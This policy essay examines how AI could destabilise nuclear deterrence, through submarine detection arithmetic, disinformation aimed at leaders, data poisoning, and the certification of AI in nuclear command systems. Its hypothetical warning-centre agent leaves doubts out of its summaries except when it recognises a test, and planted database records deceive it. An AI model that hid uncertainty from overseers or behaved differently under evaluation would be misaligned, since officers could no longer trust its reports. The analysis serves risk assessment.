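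His own figures make a tenfold saving look optimistic. The launch companies Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace put 28% to 48% of their spending into research and development and another 21% to 22% into administration. If AI did all of that work for free, production would still cost 31% to 51% of the present total, so rockets would become only two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut production costs by two-thirds to four-fifths.

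Pimpale's partial answer is that the price of bought-in components also covers a lot of research and testing. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost a few thousand. But the savings possible on a star tracker may not be possible on propellant or welding.

### Why an attacker has to find nearly everything

Suppose a state has ten missile submarines at sea and an attacker has a 90% chance of locating each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of locating all ten is:

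P(all ten located) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

An attacker with seemingly excellent intelligence would therefore miss at least one submarine about 65% of the time, and one submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities.

| Chance of locating each submarine | Chance of locating all ten | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

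The attacker also has to destroy the submarines it finds. If it destroys 90% of those it locates, its chance of destroying any given submarine falls to 81%, and its chance of destroying all ten falls to 12%.

Missile defence would help by allowing for a few undetected submarines. The chance that no more than one of the ten submarines escapes detection is 74%. But if one escaped and fired 80 warheads, a defence that stopped each warhead with 95% probability would have less than a 2% chance of stopping them all.

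The assumption of independence favours the defender here. Suppose a new sensor works on every submarine in nine weeks out of ten and on none in the remaining week, perhaps because of the weather. The attacker still locates nine submarines on average, but now has a 90% chance of locating all ten if it has to choose in advance when to strike. If it can first check that the sensor is working, its chance is higher. AI might well create this kind of shared weakness, because one method of detection could work against a whole class of submarines.

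Small nuclear forces are much less protected because an attacker has fewer submarines to find. Britain can launch its own nuclear weapons only from submarines, and it normally has one on patrol. An attacker with a 90% chance of finding that submarine has a 90% chance of finding all the nuclear weapons Britain has at sea.

### The physics of looking for a submarine

Better software can't remove all the physical obstacles to finding submarines. Radar doesn't penetrate far into sea water, so radar satellites are used to detect the wake that a moving submarine sometimes leaves on the surface. Pimpale notes that this works only in certain conditions. Satellites with lasers could detect stationary submarines within 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather.

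Laser detection depends heavily on how clear the water is. Suppose, with invented figures, that the water removes 2% of the light per metre. A pulse that travels 200 metres down and back passes through 400 metres of water, which leaves about one part in 3,000 of its light. If slightly murkier water removes 4% per metre, only about one part in 12 million is left. AI can pick a weak signal out of noise, but at some point too little light returns for any program to use.

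A sighting also goes out of date, because a submarine moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 80 square kilometres after half an hour, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile. Pimpale therefore thinks that an attacker would also need underwater drones to follow each submarine, but that present drones are not autonomous enough.

Mobile launchers cause a similar problem on land. In a discussion published by ChinaTalk, Vaddi gave the example of a launcher in a forest that may have moved since it was last seen, so the United States might have to fire two or three nuclear weapons at it. He expects navies to use AI to avoid detection as well, but he said that even a 10% increase in the risk to American submarines might change how the United States deploys its forces. If each of ten submarines had a 10% chance of being lost, nine would survive on average,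 so planners may react long before their deterrent is in real danger.

An attacker might try to destroy the command sites before anyone could order retaliation. Pimpale says a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, leaving almost no time for the conferences and the president's decision. This threat depends more on missiles than on AI. McGuire said in the ChinaTalk discussion that the United States has planned extensively for a strike on its leaders.

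States already attack nuclear forces with non-nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ukraine struck five Russian air bases in June 2025 with drones launched from nearby trucks, reportedly hitting nuclear-capable bombers. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) says that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan. Neither attack needed AGI, but bombers parked at known bases are far easier targets than submarines at sea.

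### Why belief may matter more than capability

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn about nuclear instability, but they also doubt that AGI would give one state complete dominance. Dominance might require a very large lead, because a rival with slightly weaker AI could still build countermeasures. The rival could also steal the leader's models or resort to sabotage, which is the threat that mutual assured AI malfunction relies on.

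In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said that deterrence works by making an attack look too dangerous or too uncertain. This favours the defender, who only needs to leave the attacker in serious doubt. An attacker would have plenty of doubt if it had to rely on an untested system to find ten submarines on the same morning.

However, the defender has doubts too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research suggesting that a government's mere impression that a rival can find its weapons may undermine deterrence. The government might put its forces on higher alert and take ambiguous signs of attack more seriously. Pimpale expects such a government to build more weapons and rely more on launch on warning, even before the rival has finished its satellites.

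Fear of external AI could also change how a state uses AI in its own command system. Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states with more confidence in their second-strike capability are less likely to integrate AI in dangerous ways. A state that feared losing its submarines would have more reason to let software speed up its response. An assessor who studied only integrated AI could identify the danger of that software but would miss the reason for installing it, and might recommend safeguards that a frightened government would reject.

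### False information

AI can also mislead a leader without attacking any weapon or military network. Shaw and colleagues interviewed 32 specialists for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Several feared that adversaries would target the president's sources of information, leading to "good decisions based on bad information". False reports might provoke mistaken retaliation, make a real attack look false, or persuade a president that the forces were unreliable or disloyal.

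AI can already fabricate a voice or video of a trusted adviser. One interviewee thought such fakes could reach a leader through insecure channels, outside the military's own system. Another pointed out that a language model can produce a detailed, polished briefing instantly, so a president might wrongly assume that staff had thought carefully about its contents.

Conversations among NTI's science advisers raised the concern that keeping a human in the loop "may be a necessary but insufficient approach", because AI can corrupt the information that person relies on. This concern prompted NTI's study, but the interviews did not test it, and the interviewees did not agree on a common position. Kimball goes further, saying outright that the human-in-the-loop principle is insufficient, partly because states have no agreed definitions or means of enforcing it.

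Corrupted data may be harder to notice than a fake video. Intelligence staffs use commercial satellite images and other purchased data, and language models learn from huge collections of text that outsiders can add to. Shaw and colleagues report that Edward Geist of RAND predicts inserting false data into an adversary's systems will become easier than detecting it. If he is right, this would also help states hide their weapons, because an attacker could not trust its own data on where their submarines were.

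Shaw and colleagues describe one safeguard in which several different models vote on a warning. If three models each err 1% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about 0.03% of the time. As with the warning sensors, a shared fault, such as corrupted data fed to all three models, would remove the benefit.

The people who operate nuclear forces are targets too. Security vetters look for staff who might be open to blackmail, but they assume that an adversary can't make reliable people vulnerable. Shaw and colleagues warn that AI could use data from phones and social media to identify thousands of these staff and send each one tailored messages. An adversary would not need access to a military computer to distract a missile crew with false news about their families.

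Vaddi and McGuire are less worried. Vaddi thinks specialists may have paid too much attention to cyber weaknesses in nuclear decision support, given how slowly AI is being introduced there. McGuire points out that AI can also identify fakes. However, detection programs also raise false alarms, as the warning satellite does. If one urgent video in 20 is fake, and a program catches 95% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of genuine videos, half of the videos it flags will be genuine.

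Ordinary warning procedures offer better protection because a fabricated video can't put a missile track on a radar screen. A fake is more likely to make the next alarm seem more credible than it is, like the false report of dispersing missiles described earlier.

### What would need AGI, and what would change minds

Existing AI can fabricate media, help corrupt data and compromise some hardened networks when it starts inside them. More capable AI would make these attacks cheaper and harder to stop, but researchers can study them without waiting for AGI.

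Today's AI can help analyse sonar and satellite data, which might put individual submarines at risk. But a complete disarming strike on a large nuclear power would need satellites, drones and interceptors, and building them cheaply enough would require AI that did most of the engineering. Pimpale doesn't call this AGI, but by many definitions it would be close. The AI would also have to give one state a long lead over rivals working on countermeasures.

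| Danger | Evidence that should worry a sceptic | Evidence that should reassure someone who is worried |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | A model enters a hardened range from outside and evades experienced defenders | Defenders repeatedly stop the best models in the same range |
| Loss of submarines or mobile launchers | A navy tracks its own submarines continuously for weeks, in bad weather and deep water | Crews who know the detection method can reliably avoid it |
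| False information | Trained officers act on planted reports despite checking other sources | Officers reject the reports in time, without also rejecting genuine ones |

Evidence on intrusion may come soon. According to Mathur, AISI plans to test the next version of Zero Energy from starting positions inside and outside the network. Adding a team of human defenders would make the results more useful for nuclear command.

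Military exercises could provide the evidence on false information within a year or two. Submarine detection will be much harder to judge, because a navy would keep it secret if it learned to track submarines or discovered that its own could be tracked. Outsiders may have to infer the answer from what governments buy. Several governments moving warheads from submarines to other forces would be a stronger sign that submarines had become easier to track than any published forecast.

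## What each choice of scope puts at risk

Following one piece of software over several years helps to compare the four views of scope. Suppose a warning centre installs a program in 2028 that reads messages from satellites and radars and writes a half-page summary for the duty officer. Its model is fixed, and it can read only those messages. It has handled 3,000 test events without a serious error, so the authorities certify it. In 2031 the contractor delivers an update that replaces the model with a general-purpose agent but leaves the officer's screen unchanged. The agent can query 12 other systems, including an intelligence database at a conventional headquarters.

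The program is fictional, but an update like this is plausible. In January the Department of War (2026), formerly the Department of Defense, ordered its digital office to have the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. The department doesn't mention nuclear command in its strategy, but it promises AI models to three million staff "at all classification levels". The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* also describes plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on classified networks.

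### One program under four reviews

Suppose the 2031 version has four faults:

- It occasionally reports a radar track that no radar recorded.
- It fills gaps in the sensor data with intelligence reports, so a mistaken report can make a doubtful satellite reading look certain.
- A rival's AI has planted false records in the intelligence database.
- During training, officers gave higher marks to confident summaries. The agent therefore leaves out doubts, except when it recognises a test.

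Four reviewers, one for each view of scope, now examine the update.

| Fault | Narrow AI only | Current general-purpose models | By function | Including AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented radar track | Catches it only by repeating the old tests | Catches it | Catches it if the testers know that language models do this | Catches it if today's models still get enough attention |
| Intelligence mixed with sensor data | Misses it | Catches it if the tests include the agent's connections | Catches it | Same as for current models |
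| Planted records | Misses them | Finds that the agent is easy to deceive | Catches them if the boundary includes the headquarters | Considers them but can't say how likely they are |
| Doubts left out except in tests | Can't judge | Can't judge from ordinary tests | Can't judge | Looks for the fault but can't rule it out |

A reviewer who covers only narrow AI could refuse to assess the agent, which would at least leave it without approval. It would be worse to call the agent narrow because its job is narrow, and let the 2028 certificate stand. The 3,000 clean trials were run on a model that the contractor has since replaced. The new model has had no trials, so the 3/n rule gives no upper limit for its failure rate.

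Repeating the old tests would help less than it seems, because the 2028 program had only one route from message to summary. An agent that makes five queries in a row, choosing among 12 systems each time, can take any of 248,832 (12⁵) routes.

The functional reviewer has a different problem. The program's official job is still to summarise warnings, so the job description won't show any change. The reviewer has to trace where each sentence of the summary comes from to find that the program draws on the intelligence database, which means the summary and the intelligence briefing are no longer independent evidence.

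Only the reviewer who includes AGI looks for omitted doubts, though this reviewer can't prove that there are none. The reviewer would have been most useful in 2028, by asking what officers could still check if someone replaced the model with a far more capable one. The obvious answer is the raw sensor messages, shown on a separate screen that the program can't alter. That screen would have given officers a chance of noticing any of the four faults, and it wouldn't have required a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

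### Approvals that outlive the system

The harm from applying an old approval to a changed system is well documented in nuclear power. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators in two reactors at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011. Under American rules, an operator may change a licensed plant without first asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) if it evaluates the change against eight criteria and finds that it doesn't need approval. Edison concluded that it needed approval only for some related changes, such as new rules for inspecting the generators' tubes. NRC inspectors reviewed Edison's evaluation and found nothing wrong.

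On 31 January 2012, one of San Onofre's new steam generators leaked. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) reports that more than 100 tubes had worn against each other within about a year, because a design error had made conditions inside the generators harsher than the engineers expected. The estimated radiation dose to the public was tiny, but neither reactor ran again.

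The NRC's staff and its Inspector General drew different lessons. The staff thought the rule was sound because it only decides which changes the regulator reviews. Edison was supposed to verify the design before applying the rule, and could not have evaluated an error nobody had recognised. The Inspector General found that inspectors had missed opportunities to spot weaknesses in Edison's paperwork, which omitted at least 14 changed calculation methods. A former NRC official told the inquiry that Edison should have requested a licence amendment, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*.

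The staff are probably right that better paperwork would not have revealed the error. That is a reason to be wary of any rule that lets a system's owner judge whether a change matters. In 2031 the contractor could honestly report that the warning program still did the same job, because nobody would know yet that the agent was leaving out doubts.

A good record in one set of conditions can also give false assurance about another. The first Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, used guidance software that had worked well on the slower Ariane 4. Ariane 5's higher speed produced a number too large for the software to store, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

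There is no documented case of a sudden gain in AI capability catching a nuclear command system unprepared, so this harm is inferred. But such gains do occur. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on AISI's hardest cyber range, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it finished. Someone who had assessed the warning network against the older model would have had a poor idea of what the newer one could do.

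An assessment limited to narrow AI can still cover AI outside the command system, since a rival's program for choosing targets may also be narrow. It misses such programs if it also excludes everything outside the command system. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, gives a historical reason to include them. In 1982 and 1983 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff set up a unit to study ways of attacking Soviet nuclear command, which included jamming Soviet communications networks and injecting false signals into them. Ford assumes that such attacks are still possible and that AI may make them easier.

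Ford, a former senior arms control official at the State Department, worries more about AI in conventional war than about AI inside nuclear command. A program built to win a conventional war might recommend striking a headquarters that also controls nuclear weapons, and the enemy could mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. This scenario is also hypothetical, but it could happen even if neither side used AI in its nuclear command system.

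### When AGI takes over the assessment

Including AGI risks filling an assessment with claims that nobody can test. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that engineers can establish safety only for a particular use in particular conditions. Aviation regulators, for example, approve a specific aircraft design against specific requirements, and have no test for the safety of vehicles in general. The paper also objects to developers' assurances that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has defined such a catastrophe or said how unlikely it must be. Khlaaf and Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry.

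The objection applies when an NC3 assessor writes that AGI might manipulate a president, because no engineer could say what result would prove the claim wrong or whether a safeguard had reduced the danger. An exercise can show whether officers use the separate screen in the warning centre to catch mistakes, so the objection doesn't apply to that safeguard.

Khlaaf and Myers West also argue that talk of existential risk and an arms race has displaced established safety engineering. They cite Task Force Lima as one example. The Pentagon set it up to create a framework for evaluating general-purpose models, but it ended with the creation of a unit for rapid AI experiments and few details about how that unit would test its systems. This is evidence that careful testing became a lower priority, but it doesn't show that concern about AGI was the cause. Commercial pressure or impatience among commanders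 could have had the same effect. The claim that studying AGI would take money from work on present faults in NC3 therefore still rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence.

There is no documented case of military participants leaving because an assessment included AGI. The Institute for Security and Technology's second phase offers a little evidence that the subject does not drive them away, since two retired Air Force generals sit on its executive committee with Malo Bourgon, whose institute warns about superintelligence. But the first phase expressly excluded AGI, which may have made the generals easier to recruit.

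Support for preventive action is the best-documented of these harms. Ford and Craig Wiener have proposed a policy called "Persistent Offensive Preclusion of Adversary AI", under which the United States would stop rivals from acquiring superintelligence and perhaps "roll back whatever progress" they had made. They consider this strategically necessary because they think a rival's superintelligence would be so dangerous. Although it is not government policy, the proposal shows that an assessment written to encourage caution could supply arguments for sabotage.

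Leaving AGI out would not remove those arguments. Ford thinks some of the same logic applies to AI well below that level. The Department of War's strategy doesn't mention AGI, but it calls military AI a race and says the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". An assessor could do more to discourage preventive action by accompanying any warning about a rival's AI with a description of how an attack on a data centre might look to that rival's missile-warning officers.

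### Short shelf lives and wide boundaries

An assessment limited to current models soon goes out of date. Payne's crisis games, published in 2026, tested GPT-5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within months. The Institute for Security and Technology published its primer five months after its workshop. If armed forces replaced their models every 30 days, an assessment that took five months to publish would describe a model five versions old.

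Official rules change more slowly still. The Air Force issued its current safety criteria for nuclear weapons software in 2020 and amended them in 2022. Specialists met in June 2025 to rewrite them, and the new edition was expected later that year, according to Air Force Materiel Command's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025).

A review by function lasts longer but can leave its staff too little time for each item. If five specialists each had 1,800 working hours a year and the boundary included the 5,000 outside feeds in the earlier example, they could spend less than two hours on each feed. The NRC works under a similar limit. Dapas and colleagues describe its inspections as a sampling process that isn't designed to examine every part of an operator's programme. They add that more hours on plant changes would require a larger budget or fewer hours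 on something else. The inspectors who saw nothing wrong with Edison's evaluation were sampling from many plant changes, although that may not be why they missed its weaknesses.

### Assessing in stages

An assessor can avoid some of these harms by dividing the work into stages. The assessor runs detailed quantitative tests on present systems, examines advanced AI in a separate set of scenarios, and specifies in advance which events will reopen the whole assessment.

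For the 2028 program, the detailed stage would cover the fixed model, the messages it reads and the officers who use it. A scenario might then replace that model with an agent able to do any job in the warning centre. The assessor would ask which facts an officer could still confirm without the agent, how long that would take, and how the officer could disconnect the agent, rather than multiply guesses to get an annual probability of disaster. Where a decision depends on a number, such as how soon AGI might arrive, the assessor can give a range and say whether the recommendation would change within it.

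Keeping the stages separate lets a reader who thinks AGI is science fiction still rely on the test results. But that reader can also skip the scenarios, and nobody has studied whether officials act on scenarios presented separately. The assessor can reduce that risk by moving any cheap precaution, such as the separate screen, into the main list of recommendations.

The reopening events need wording that leaves little room for argument. These are possible triggers for the warning program:

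| Event | What would reopen the assessment |
|---|---|
| Model change | Anyone replaces or retrains the model, even if its job stays the same |
| New access | The program can read from or send to a system that was not on the 2028 list |
| Capability threshold | Any available model evades human defenders in a test network, or persuades trained officers to accept a planted error |
| Incident | A summary contradicts the sensor messages, whether or not anyone acts on it |

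The 2031 update would set off the first two triggers. The capability threshold covers AI anywhere, including a rival's, so it could reopen the assessment even if nobody had changed the program. A model change or new access should suspend the certificate automatically until a new review is complete. If the certificate stayed valid during the review, the contractor would have little reason to hurry.

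### Triggers in nuclear certification

Nuclear certification rules already specify when a changed system needs review. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020) requires software to be certified before units can use it in nuclear operations. Officials use an impact statement to help decide whether a modified item must go through certification, and the Air Force Safety Center reviews every statement. Under separate criteria, the department treats certain ordinary equipment as certified only while it remains unmodified and in its intended environment.

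Some of the software rules are stricter. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) exempts certain software certified by the National Security Agency from recertification, but only if the processor design, clock speed, operating system and compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions) are identical to those with which it qualified. An agent that replaced a fixed model would fall far short of that standard. The manual also counts configuration and data files as software, so a new model would probably count as a change even if the code around it stayed the same.

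The warning program might fall outside these rules, though. The manual applies to software that handles data used to target, arm, launch, release, authorise or monitor the use of a nuclear weapon, or to make one safe. A program that summarises reports of an enemy's missiles may not handle such data. The manual would still cover it if it exchanged data with software that did, and the Air Force would then have to consider regression testing, repeating earlier tests to see whether a change has broken anything. An assessor who relied on the existing triggers would need to confirm that they covered the program.

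Pressure to move faster could also weaken the triggers. The Department of War's strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to AI, and sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law. The Air Force's detailed software criteria are in a departmental manual, not in law. The strategy does not say that the board may waive nuclear safety rules, which have their own waiver procedure. The board could not waive the triggers if Congress wrote them into law.

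### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

AI companies have written capability thresholds into their own safety frameworks. These thresholds are closer to the third trigger than anything in nuclear certification, because they depend on what a model can do and not on whether somebody has modified it. For example, when GPT-6 Astra reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity in 2026, OpenAI limited access to the model's full cyber capabilities but still released a public version.

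A company can also rewrite its framework. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A government that used a developer's threshold as its own trigger would have no say in such a change. To avoid this, it would need to state the threshold in its own rules and have a body such as AISI run the test.

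Khlaaf and Myers West object on principle to developers setting these thresholds, because the public bears the risk and should decide how much to accept. They point to safety integrity levels, an established engineering scale that limits how often a safety function may fail when needed. The scale can also be used to estimate how much work a trigger would create. The table applies the 3/n rule to each level, assuming a specialist takes half an hour to grade an answer and works 160 hours a month.

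| Safety integrity level | Highest failure rate | Clean trials needed | Specialists needed to grade them in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30 | Fewer than 1 |
| 2 | 1% | 300 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 9 or 10 |
| 4 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 94 |

If the warning program had to meet level 3 and received a new model every month, nine or ten specialists would do nothing but grade its answers. They would probably start to skim, or their superiors would start to grant exceptions. If the model were updated every two years, specialists would do that work only once in that time. Warning software should therefore be exempt from the 30-day rule, even if that leaves officers with an older model than the rest of the department.

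The incident trigger worked at San Onofre, where the operator shut the reactor down rapidly after a small leak. The first failure in nuclear command may not be so harmless, so officers would have to report mistakes that did no damage. If a duty officer noticed an invented radar track in a summary and ignored it, the assessment would not be reopened.
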